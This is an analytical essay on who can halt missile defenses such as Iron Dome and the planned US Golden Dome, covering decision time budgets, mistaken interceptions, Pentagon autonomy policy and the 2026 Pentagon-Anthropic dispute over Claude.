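Five soldiers usually work a shift of about three and a half hours together in the control trailer, according to Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*. They are a commanding officer, a technician and the operators who handle interceptions. The commander of a battery in northern Israel told Ynet that her crew identifies each target and decides within seconds whether to intercept it or let it fall "according to policy".

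*The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome*, a page on the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) website, says soldiers decide in less than seven seconds. An officer quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams* says operators have only three to five seconds in some incidents and longer in others, and can tell which from the rocket's trajectory.

Israel Today reports that a soldier always makes the final decision and presses the firing switch. If so, Iron Dome is semi-automatic, and it is hard to see how a soldier could keep up during a heavy attack. Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* quotes an expert who says a launcher can fire all 20 interceptors in about ten seconds. A soldier who spends five seconds on each target could approve only two in that time. Perhaps crews rarely need to fire that fast, or one press can release several interceptors, or the computer can sometimes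 fire by itself.

These public accounts do not settle the question. They also leave out how close to a building a rocket must be expected to land to count as a threat, who may order a whole battery to stop, and how late in flight a crew can still destroy an interceptor. Israel has good reason to keep such details from its enemies. But most of the accounts come from serving soldiers or the army's website, and the army has an interest in stressing human judgment.

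### A time budget for one launch

Whether a person can stop an interceptor launch depends mainly on how long the incoming rocket is in the air. Israel's Home Front Command, which runs civil defense, gives people in towns beside Gaza about 15 seconds after the siren to reach shelter and people in Tel Aviv about 90. The rocket has already been flying for a few seconds when the siren sounds. The shortest flights may last only 15 seconds in total, according to the weapons website Military Machine, so the time budget below includes detection in those 15 seconds.

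Haimovich said his crews had five seconds to decide when they saw what looked like rockets coming from five kilometers away. If the rocket's whole flight lasts 15 seconds, the other ten must cover detection and the interceptor's flight. The table assumes three seconds for detection and seven for the interceptor. For Tel Aviv, it allows the interceptor 20 seconds, since it may travel farther from its launcher to meet a longer-range rocket.

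The table also allows the person two seconds to notice a problem, three to decide, and one to transmit the order. Three seconds is the low end of what the officer in The Jerusalem Post described. The other times, for both machines and people, are assumptions chosen to show how the total is calculated.

| Seconds | Town beside Gaza | Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 15 | 90 |
| Radar detects the rocket and predicts its impact point | −3 | −3 |
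| Interceptor flies to the rocket | −7 | −20 |
| **Engagement window left for people** | **5** | **67** |
| Person notices a mistake, decides and transmits a halt | −6 | −6 |
| **Time to spare** | **−1** | **61** |

Near Gaza, a halt usually comes a second too late to stop an interceptor. A quick soldier might just manage it, but has no time to ask anyone else. Over Tel Aviv, the same soldier has a minute to spare.

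A halt helps only if noticing a problem, deciding to stop and transmitting the order together take less time than remains in the engagement window. This applies to any defense, including one that must hit a missile while its engines are still burning.

Several things can shorten the 67-second window. A computer in automatic mode may launch as soon as it is ready, which leaves almost no time to stop the launch. A crew may also want to keep time for a second shot in case the first misses. Fabian (2023), the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that in May 2023 an interceptor suffered a technical fault and missed a rocket, which then hit a home in Rehovot, in central Israel, and killed one person. If seeing a miss and flying a second interceptor took 25 seconds, the window would shrink to 42 seconds. A saturation attack would leave even less time for each rocket.

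Distance also affects how much harm a false halt does. If a crew defending Tel Aviv wrongly holds fire on a single rocket for ten seconds, it still has 57 seconds to launch, provided somebody notices the error. Beside Gaza, a false halt is irreversible almost at once, so the case for making halts harder is strongest there. But crews there also have the least time to use any halt, so a stricter rule would rarely change what they do.

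### Gunfire and Israel's own shells

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel fired at machine-gun bullets from a live-fire exercise by Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza. The radar had misidentified the heavy machine-gun fire as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim. Sirens sent thousands of people running to shelters. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, counts about 20 interceptors, while Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, counts ten, so the launches wasted between half a million and a million dollars.

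Haimovich denied any human or technical error. The military had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border, and he said his crews did not take chances with civilians' lives. Firing was the right decision given five seconds and what looked like a rocket aimed at a community, because the expected cost of not firing was much higher than $50,000.

Nobody could realistically have halted the first launch. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018), officials needed a few minutes to realize that something was wrong. They realized it partly because the interceptors had blown themselves up after finding no target. Zitun describes interceptors launching one after another during several minutes of sirens, so a quicker crew might have saved some of the later ones. But a crew that sees an interceptor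 find nothing may conclude that it missed a real rocket, which is a reason to fire again.

The military had more time to act before the shooting started. In November 2015, gunfire inside Gaza had led a battery near Ashkelon to launch an interceptor when there was no rocket to hit, after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The military could have expected the same mistake during a large Hamas drill that press photographers attended. Lowering the sensitivity for those hours would have partly halted the system, but it would have risked missing a real rocket fired under cover of the exercise.

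Israel has since launched interceptors at its own fire and at false targets. On 28 July 2026, Israel National News reported that an interceptor had launched by mistake at Israeli artillery fire directed at Lebanon, and on 5 August it reported a similar launch at Israeli fire inside southern Lebanon. The army announced another launch on 18 August, at a "false target" near the border village of Zar'it, according to Israel National News' *Interceptor launched at false target near Lebanese border* (2026). On 25 September the army blamed a false identification for a launch toward southern Lebanon, Israel National News reported. The army did not name the defense system in these statements, so some of the interceptors may not have come from Iron Dome.

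A fifth launch, on 5 September, did involve Iron Dome, according to the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. The interceptor targeted Israeli fire from operations in the southern Gaza Strip. The army at first said there had been no injuries (Fabian, 2026, *IDF says it mistakenly launched interceptor missile*). But *Nueve gazatíes heridos por un interceptor israelí* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color, cited medical sources in Gaza who said falling debris had wounded nine people in Gaza City. The army confirmed to EFE that the interceptor had hit its target over the city. The accounts may differ because the army issued its statement soon after the launch, before it knew about the injuries.

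A soldier in the control trailer has little chance of catching this kind of error in five seconds, because an Israeli shell can look much like an enemy one on radar. The gunners know whose shell it is before they fire it. If artillery units sent their planned fire to the air defense network, a computer could almost instantly block interceptor launches against shells on matching paths. The block could also protect an enemy rocket on a similar path, so it would have to be narrow and expire quickly.

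El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reported that in March 2026 shells fired during an attempt to intercept missiles damaged homes inside Israel. Israeli reports describe a helicopter pursuing a drone. According to Ynet's *Homes in Galilee accidentally hit by IAF helicopter during Hezbollah drone interception*, the helicopter's cannon shells hit homes in a kibbutz, and nobody was hurt. Halting Iron Dome could not have prevented this damage.

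Early suspicions that an interceptor had crashed in the northern city of Nahariya also appear to have been wrong. Fabian's *4 wounded during Hezbollah attack; IDF checking if failed interceptor impacted Nahariya* reports that footage seemed to show the crash during a Hezbollah attack. The military later said the impact was most likely a direct rocket hit, according to The Media Line's *Hezbollah Rocket Hits Nahariya Residential Area, Injuring 6 as Northern Front Escalates*.

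Even a correct interception can cause damage on the ground. On 20 March 2026, falling debris damaged a home in Rehovot during a barrage from Iran while the family sheltered in a reinforced room, according to Ynet's *Fourth rocket barrage hits central Israel; home struck in Rehovot, family unharmed* (2026). Halting that interception would have spared the house from debris but let the incoming missile continue, so debris is a reason to halt only when the target is harmless.

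### Interceptors destroyed in flight

Iron Dome crews can sometimes stop an interceptor after launch. In May 2021, during a war with Hamas, an interceptor headed for an Israeli F-15, and the Iron Dome crew ordered it to self-destruct seconds before impact, according to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021). The pilots learned of the incident only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage to the fuselage.

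Israel National News, citing Channel 12, adds that the interceptor was launched at a rocket, then changed direction and locked on to the jet for reasons that were still unclear. If so, the launch was correct, and no rule about approving launches would have protected the jet. The crew protected it by destroying the interceptor, and neither account mentions anyone asking a higher command for permission. If the crew had needed to ask, the F-15 might have been lost. But destroying the interceptor also let the rocket fly on, unless a second interceptor was on its way.

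A crew that can destroy an interceptor in flight has more time to catch a mistake. Near Gaza, the interceptor's seven-second flight adds to the five-second window, giving the crew up to 12 seconds. The last second or two are of little use, because shrapnel can still damage an aircraft at close range and debris falls on whoever is below. Destroying an interceptor that late also leaves no time to launch another if the target turns out to be a real rocket.

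A longer flight gives the computer time to correct its prediction of where a missile will land. On 23 July 2018, Israel fired two interceptors from David's Sling, its system for longer-range threats, at Syrian missiles that seemed to be heading for Israeli territory. While the interceptors were in flight, the system recalculated that the missiles would land inside Syria, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The interceptors received an order to self-destruct. One did, but a later report said the other had come down in Syria, so the order does not guarantee that an interceptor will be destroyed.

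Some failures may happen too quickly for anyone to react. In August 2024, an Iron Dome interceptor hit an Israeli navy patrol boat during an exchange of fire with Hezbollah, killing one sailor and wounding two, according to All Israel News' *IDF*. The army called it a rare malfunction. Whether an order to self-destruct could have saved the sailor depends on how long the interceptor was off course before it struck, and whether anyone in the trailer could see that it was.

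### Stopping one launch, one battery or the whole network

The wider a halt reaches, the more people it exposes and the longer it usually takes to send.

| What stops | Who is exposed | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| One launch | People near that rocket's predicted impact point | Fire at every other rocket |
| One battery | The towns it covers, unless another battery also covers them | The other batteries, and its own radar if the crew leaves it on |
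| The whole network | Everyone under short-range rocket fire | Sirens and shelters, and the longer-range defenses if the order leaves them out |

Halting one launch to save a friendly jet puts the people under one rocket at risk, while halting the whole network quickly puts many more at risk. Reuters cites a reported interception rate of about 90 percent for the Hamas attack of October 2023. If 100 rockets headed for built-up areas in one minute, about ten would get through at that rate, but all 100 would if the network were halted for that minute.

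A wider halt makes more sense if the same fault affects many batteries. In March 2018, the raised sensitivity caused errors at more than one battery, and stopping a single launch would not have corrected the fault. Halting the whole network would have done no harm that night, because no rockets were coming, but nobody could be sure of that until officials had examined the data. Returning the sensitivity to its earlier setting would have fixed the fault and kept most of the protection.

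Stopping a whole battery may help in a case between these two, such as when a radar keeps reporting targets that don't exist. Holding fire would add little risk if another battery covered the same towns. If none did, the battery commander would have to choose between false launches and leaving the towns undefended.

Time also limits who can order each kind of halt. A soldier in the trailer can stop one interceptor within seconds, but an order to halt the whole network has to travel from a headquarters to every crew. That takes more than five seconds, so the order can prevent later launches but can't stop most interceptors already in flight. Requiring a second senior officer to agree would guard against a false halt of the whole network, which would expose the most people. The slight delay matters less for an order that is already slow. Near Gaza, the same requirement for a single launch would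 use up all the time available.

When there is time, Israel already lets senior commanders decide whether to fire. A Patriot officer told Ynet that when she spotted an unidentified target, she radioed the commander of the Air Force and got permission to fire. An Iron Dome crew facing a rocket from five kilometers away does not have time to ask him, so it has to decide itself.

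## Golden Dome: halting a defense that covers a whole country

Golden Dome, the missile defense that the United States is planning, would protect the whole country, partly with interceptors in orbit. An Iron Dome battery protects a few towns, and its crew sits in a trailer nearby. A false halt of Golden Dome could leave more than 300 million people exposed, and any order to halt the orbital interceptors would have to reach them by radio.

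### What the Pentagon is building

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome program in January 2025. His order calls for a defense against "ballistic, hypersonic, advanced cruise missiles, and other next-generation aerial attacks", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. Today's defense of the US homeland is much narrower. Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, described it to senators as a single layer of ground-based interceptors meant to stop a small attack from North Korea, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026).

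General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, outlined two stages in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would connect mostly existing weapons to defend against a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders, and against a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. The second, due by 2035, would add lasers and other new technology.

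The 2028 version may be modest. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests it could consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska, Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear forces' headquarters. If so, Army doctrine would already cover many of the ways to halt it.

The orbital interceptors are further off. Twelve companies are building prototypes, and Guetlein announced in August that all twelve had passed the first ground tests. By the start of December the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to build the interceptors' control software, and two more from another part of the program. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, citing Bloomberg, says the companies performed too poorly in that first round. Flight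 tests are due to begin in 2027, and the Space Force hopes to demonstrate an early capability in 2028.

Cost could still change these plans. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. Guetlein says the budget office priced a different design. He has said he will give up the orbital interceptors if they cost too much. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with money the Pentagon had already committed.

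### Three or four minutes of burning engine

An orbital interceptor is most useful against a missile in its boost phase, while the engine is still burning. The missile is bright then and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop all of them.

A 2003 study of boost-phase defense by the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, estimated that an intercontinental missile burns for about four minutes if it uses liquid fuel and three minutes or less if it uses solid fuel. The shorter figure matters more for the future. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) reports that China is building hundreds of solid-fueled missiles and that North Korea has tested them repeatedly.

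Only part of that time is available for a decision, because satellites have to detect the launch and work out the missile's path, and the interceptor has to reach the missile before its engine stops. Suppose detection and tracking take one minute and the interceptor averages four kilometers per second. Against a solid-fueled missile that burns for three minutes, the interceptor has 120 seconds to fly and can reach 480 kilometers. Each second a person spends on approval cuts that reach by four kilometers.

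If interceptors have a shorter reach, the defense needs more of them. Each one covers a circle whose area is proportional to the square of its radius, so halving the reach quadruples the number needed. The table shows this calculation for both kinds of missile.

| Time spent on approval | Reach against solid fuel | Interceptors needed | Reach against liquid fuel | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
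| None | 480 km | Baseline | 720 km | Baseline |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | 1.8 times as many | 600 km | 1.4 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4 times as many | 480 km | 2.3 times as many |

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a network of orbital interceptors could cost more than $700 billion. If that price assumes immediate launch and rises in proportion to the number of interceptors, a 30-second approval step would add over $500 billion for a defense against solid-fueled missiles. This rough calculation ignores the time an interceptor needs to speed up, which makes any delay matter more, but it explains why designers want no approval step.

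A halt would not reduce the defense's reach, because the computer could launch at once and a person could still call off the interceptor during its flight, which lasts up to two minutes in this example. A mistaken launch caught in time would waste one interceptor and leave a temporary gap in coverage. An easy halt may therefore be the only practical human check in the boost phase, which is an argument against making it harder to use.

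That check would work for one or two launches but not for hundreds. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, point out that many interceptors might be able to reach each missile in a large attack, and the system would have to choose among them within seconds while sorting real launches from decoys and debris. They argue that this leaves no time for a person to decide on each shot. They favor the program and write from the defense industry's point of view, but the number of choices and the short time available support their conclusion.

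The main risk of wrongful engagement is firing at a harmless rocket. Countries and companies launch more than 200 rockets into orbit every year, some with people aboard, and nobody has ever launched an intercontinental missile at the United States. In the first minutes of flight, it can be hard to tell where a rocket is going. Shooting down a Chinese crew on the way to their space station would directly kill only a few people, but China might take it as an act of war.

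Operators can handle much of that risk before launch day. Governments often announce space launches and missile tests, and operators could block fire on rockets from a given site for a given hour. An enemy could use an announced launch as cover, so the block would have to apply only to a rocket that follows the announced path.

A false halt in the boost phase is less final than one near Gaza, as long as later layers exist. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so ground-based interceptors would still have a chance to hit it. Their job would be harder, though, because the missile may by then have released several warheads and many decoys.

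### Who would move the setting

At a conference on 14 September, Guetlein said that control of Golden Dome can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, Gopalaswamy and Dant report. This means that a person approves each engagement, as in semi-automatic mode. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation".

Others want to go further. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, says the system must manage the battle without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has called for an automated network that can respond in milliseconds (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

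Gopalaswamy and Dant compare Guetlein's plan to a slider and ask who moves it. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, and the answer may be secret. MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* quotes Guetlein as saying he withholds design details to avoid giving adversaries "a heads up". The obvious candidates are the president, the head of US Northern Command, which defends the homeland, and software that reacts to what the sensors detect.

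A senior person would naturally have the authority to change the setting, but the first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to stop a surprise attack on senior people. Such an attack would arrive while the system is still at its peacetime setting, and it may kill or cut off the person who could change it. Berkowitz told senators that the system would also defend against accidental and unauthorized launches, which would come without rising tension. Human approval may be quick enough for a single stray missile, at least for the ground-based interceptors. Stopping a surprise salvo would require either a deputy who already has the authority to switch to automatic or a peacetime setting with more automation than Guetlein described.

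Letting software change the setting avoids that problem but gives an enemy some control over it. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask what happens when an adversary has learned what triggers a change. A country could stage a threatening exercise to push the defense into automatic, then study how it behaves or wait for it to shoot at something harmless. Iran's experience in 2020 is a warning, because its crews were on the highest alert on a night when no attack came.

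Moving the setting back toward human approval is a halt if it stops shots that the computer would otherwise have taken. The number of shots it stops depends on the size of the attack. Suppose twelve operators can each approve one engagement every 20 seconds, and a ground-based layer has two minutes to engage. Together they can approve 72 engagements. In an attack of ten missiles, human approval would add a check without stopping any shots, but it would leave 128 missiles without an interceptor in an attack of 200. In the boost phase, there may be no time to approve anything, in which case the move would stop all fire.

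Any officer on watch could therefore be allowed to move the setting back on a quiet day, while doing so during a large raid could require a more senior order. But that rule works only if the raid is real. The Patriot battery that saw fifteen false missile tracks the day after Nathan White's death would have been under the stricter rule when its officers needed to hold fire.

Switching a defense to a more automated setting should also have a safeguard. If suspicious tracks are already on screen, the change can trigger a shot immediately, as the order to bring Patriot launchers to ready did in 2003. Under US doctrine, subordinate commanders may raise an air defense warning but not lower it. Applying that rule to automation would be a mistake, because a needless switch to automatic can bring down an aircraft, while a needless warning mostly means lost sleep.

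Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command as an example for Golden Dome. The command's sirens sound seconds after a radar detection with no person involved, under rules written beforehand and rehearsed against thousands of launches. Writing the rules early is good advice. The comparison is weaker for weapons, because Israel can tolerate many false sirens, and the United States has no comparable record of attacks on which to test its rules.

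### Halting one weapon in a network

Golden Dome would connect weapons that can also work separately. Guetlein has called its control system a "glue layer" on top of the existing control systems, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing Golden Dome for operations, told reporters the aim is "any sensor, best shooter," which would let a radar in one place guide a shot from another.

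This makes it harder to know what a halt covers. Suppose a Patriot crew recognizes a friendly aircraft and refuses to fire. A network that selects the best available shooter might treat that battery as busy and pass the target to the next one. Conversely, an order to stop the glue layer might leave each battery free to fire under its own rules, since Guetlein says all components can operate independently.

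To protect the aircraft, the halt has to apply to the target and reach every weapon that could engage it. That would be a national version of Patriot's engage hold. But if someone wrongly marked an incoming warhead as friendly, every layer would let it through, whereas a mistaken halt at one battery would leave the others free to shoot. The halt could reduce this risk by ending automatically as soon as the target does something no friendly aircraft could do.

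The lower layers need such a halt most, because they would operate in American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration handles more than 44,000 flights a day, more than the 41,000 sorties the coalition flew over Iraq in 30 days. On almost every day, almost every object on the screen would be harmless. Guetlein's peacetime rule requiring human approval is easy to defend for these weapons.

Requiring human approval has its own drawbacks at home. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected them but couldn't determine their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to act. No attack followed, so restraint did no known harm. Because the base had days to decide, a clearer rule about who could approve a shot would have helped more than a higher level of automation.

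### The halt as a target

An enemy who could forge an order to halt the defense would not need to defeat any interceptors. The enemy could also trick the defenders into ordering a halt by making an attack look harmless. An enemy who wanted the defense to hit the wrong target could try to stop the defenders from halting it.

Two of three senior American officers who discussed Golden Dome at a public event ranked cyberattack at or near the top of the dangers to the homeland, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. Defense Daily reports that Rafferty's task force planned to have a first stage of cyber protection, including passive monitoring for unusual activity, in place by the end of 2026. Those plans concern the whole network, and the Pentagon has not described how it would protect the means of halting it.

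The number of people who can order a halt matters more for a national system than for a single battery. Suppose officers at 50 sites can each stop the whole defense, and each site has a 1 percent chance per year that an enemy gains control of its halt command. If those chances are independent, the probability that the enemy gains control of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If a national halt requires orders from two sites, the probability that the enemy can trigger one falls to about 9 percent. That second figure would be higher if all the sites used the same software, because one flaw could give the enemy access to every site.

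The same 50 sites could safely keep the power to stop their own weapons. An enemy who gained control of one site's halt would open one gap in the defense, and other batteries or layers might cover it. So the security argument for making the defense harder to halt is strong for the whole network but fairly weak for a single site or target.

Authentication is the check that an order is genuine. A computer can verify a digital signature in a fraction of a second, but it can take much longer to establish that the right person is at the console and means to give the order. That may involve codes, a second officer or a call back. Operators can do some of this work at the start of a shift, so that halting the defense in an emergency takes a single action. However, anyone who takes over the console during the shift can then halt it too.

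A faster check seems reasonable for a halt on one interceptor in flight, because forty seconds of checking would use up a third of a two-minute boost-phase flight, and an enemy could gain at most one missed shot. A national halt justifies the slower check. Its main use is to stop a fault that would keep causing wrongful engagements, and it is unlikely to save a particular aircraft anyway because the order has to pass through so many people.

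A time limit would also reduce the damage from a forged halt, since the defense would resume unless someone renewed the order. But a genuine halt would lapse too. If the fault that prompted it remained and the enemy was blocking the renewal, the weapons would start firing at the wrong targets again. A crew can cut the power to a ground battery as a last resort, but nobody can do that for an interceptor in orbit, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does when it receives no signal.

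### The missile scenario the Pentagon put to Anthropic

In early 2026, the question of who can stop a missile defense became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The military was already using Claude on classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

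*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the first account of the scenario. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. He asked whether, if Claude could help stop them, Anthropic would refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons.

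The two sides disagree about what Amodei answered. People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. An Anthropic spokesman called the claim that officials would need permission "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defense. Amodei repeated at a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

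Landymore's *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike* relays the Washington Post's version, which has one nuclear-armed intercontinental missile instead of the hypersonic missiles. A defense official characterized Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied that too.

Michael later said on the record, in a March podcast, that AI for Golden Dome had been part of his debate with Anthropic, and he described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). This is good evidence that the Pentagon raised such a scenario. The evidence for Amodei's alleged answer is much weaker, since it comes from unnamed officials on one side of a contract dispute. Anthropic had an equally strong interest in denying it,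 but its claim about the contract language is specific, and the Pentagon could disprove it by publishing the drafts.

Michael argued that an automatic response would carry little danger because the intercept would happen in space, against a weapon already on its way to attack. He is right that no airliners fly there, but a hypersonic glider spends much of its flight in the upper atmosphere, and a boost-phase interceptor has to determine whether the rocket below is part of an attack. His other example, a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, would need to recognize friendly drones, which were in the air when Tower 22 was attacked.

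If Amodei did say that officials should call, his company would have had something like the power to halt the defense, and the halt would have stayed in force if nobody answered the phone. Ninety seconds is too short for such a call, and no supplier should have that role during an attack. If Anthropic's account is right, the company had agreed to settle the permission in advance, so no call would be needed. On either account, nobody defended asking a company for approval while missiles were in flight.

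The remaining disagreement was about who decides which weapons count as missile defense. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. He also said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's wish for a partner who would "work with me on autonomous". Anthropic said it accepted that the military makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. A contract exception can still lead to arguments over its limits, especially for a weapon that can also attack.

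The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defense work. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that Amodei and Michael fought over limits on the model's use, not access to it, in emails that a court released in July. By September, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

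Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that if one company built Golden Dome's decision software, it would become a single point of failure and have leverage over the government. They want the government to own the specification so that it can replace any supplier's part without rebuilding the rest. Changing suppliers would not remove the risk that a company's software fails or becomes unavailable during an attack.

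## What US policy and international proposals say about stopping defensive weapons

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the government to make sure no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The order resolved part of the dispute with Anthropic but did not specify who inside the armed forces may stop a weapon. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, a defensive weapon can skip the most demanding approval process only if its operators are able to stop it. The Red Cross's latest appeal and the UN's draft clause on deactivation do not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

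### Which defenses skip the senior review

The Department of Defense issued its original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version under the same title. Garamone (2023) wrote in a Pentagon news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core had not changed. The duties to make weapons stoppable did stay mostly the same, but officials also widened the exemption for defenses.

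Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military makes it available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon also created a working group to support these reviews.

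Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they still need ordinary procurement approval, testing and a legal review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms, such as ships, against time-critical or saturation attacks. A new system like Patriot would need the defensive exemption, because it could work in both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes and the semi-autonomous exemption does not cover such weapons.

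| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defenses of people | Defense of manned bases, and weapons that a crewed platform carries to defend itself | The same, plus networked defense, in which the weapon may be somewhere else |
| Defense of unmanned vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |
| Targets of exempt defenses | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
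| If an engagement exceeds the time that commanders intended | The weapon must stop or ask an operator | The same, and also if it exceeds the intended area or other constraints |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not pick new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Written record of why a weapon is exempt | No requirement | Required before development and again before fielding |

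Networked defense can make weapons harder to halt. A ship's crew can switch off a gun on its own deck even if every radio fails, but an order to stop a launcher protecting the ship from many miles away may have to travel over a communications link.

The Pentagon's exemption is oddly generous to weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. A weapon that protects people qualifies only if it is for "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defense. The Pentagon did not apply those conditions to weapons that protect drones and robotic boats, so a weapon guarding an empty boat can be exempt even when an operator would have time to approve every shot. Such a weapon may kill someone if it wrongly fires, while the military loses only a machine if the weapon wrongly holds fire. An exemption based on the number of lives at stake would be stricter for these weapons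 than for those defending a crowded base.

Limiting the exemption to defenses that target materiel excludes weapons that target people, but it probably does little to protect aircrews. A crewed aircraft is still materiel, and computers misidentified both the Tornado and Nathan White's F/A-18 as missiles.

The exemption also seems too narrow to cover Golden Dome, which is meant to protect a whole country and is hard to describe as local defense of an installation. Read literally, the text doesn't exempt a weapon that protects a city either, unless the city counts as an installation. An orbital interceptor that selects its own targets would therefore probably need the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The U.S. Congress' draft *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require notification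 of such waivers.

### Easier approval, same halt

The exemption loosens the approval requirements for fielding a weapon, but the weapon must still be stoppable. Designers of every weapon under the directive must give trained operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the weapon uses AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways.

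An exempt defense must also be operator-supervised, meaning that its operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Pentagon doesn't require this of every autonomous weapon for attack. Senior officials could approve one that nobody can override once it is searching for targets, like the scattering munitions that Work describes, if they were satisfied that commanders had exercised enough judgment beforehand. In this respect, US policy has a stricter halt requirement for exempt defenses than for offensive weapons, which is the opposite of what the case for hard-to-halt defenses would suggest.

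The exemption removes an independent check on whether a weapon can be halted. Before fielding a weapon that goes through the senior review, officials must verify that its deactivation procedures are clear and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The service that wants an exempt weapon does most of that checking itself. The 2023 requirement to document why a weapon is exempt partly makes up for this, because someone must sign a claim that others can later examine. But that record covers the weapon's intended use, not how quickly a crew can stop it.

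The Pentagon doesn't define "unacceptable levels of damage". A crew near Gaza has about five seconds, so it usually cannot stop the first interceptor. An American weapon in that position could perhaps still count as operator-supervised if its crew could stop later launches. That reading would be hard to defend for a weapon firing near an air route, where the first mistake could bring down an airliner.

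The duty to stop or ask an operator is the directive's closest equivalent to an automatic halt, but it applies only when an engagement goes outside limits that people set earlier. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the interceptor flew where and when the crew intended, and they had misidentified the target. The duty better fits the case of the Iron Dome interceptor that turned toward an Israeli F-15, because that engagement had left its intended path.

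In a saturation attack, there may be no time to get operator input when a weapon exceeds its limits, so the weapon has to stop. Commanders can avoid this by setting generous limits, such as allowing a battery to fire for 24 hours at anything within 30 kilometers that moves like a missile. The battery would rarely reach those limits, so the rule would cause few false halts but also prevent few wrongful engagements. How often the rule stops a defense therefore depends more on the limits commanders set than on the rule's wording.

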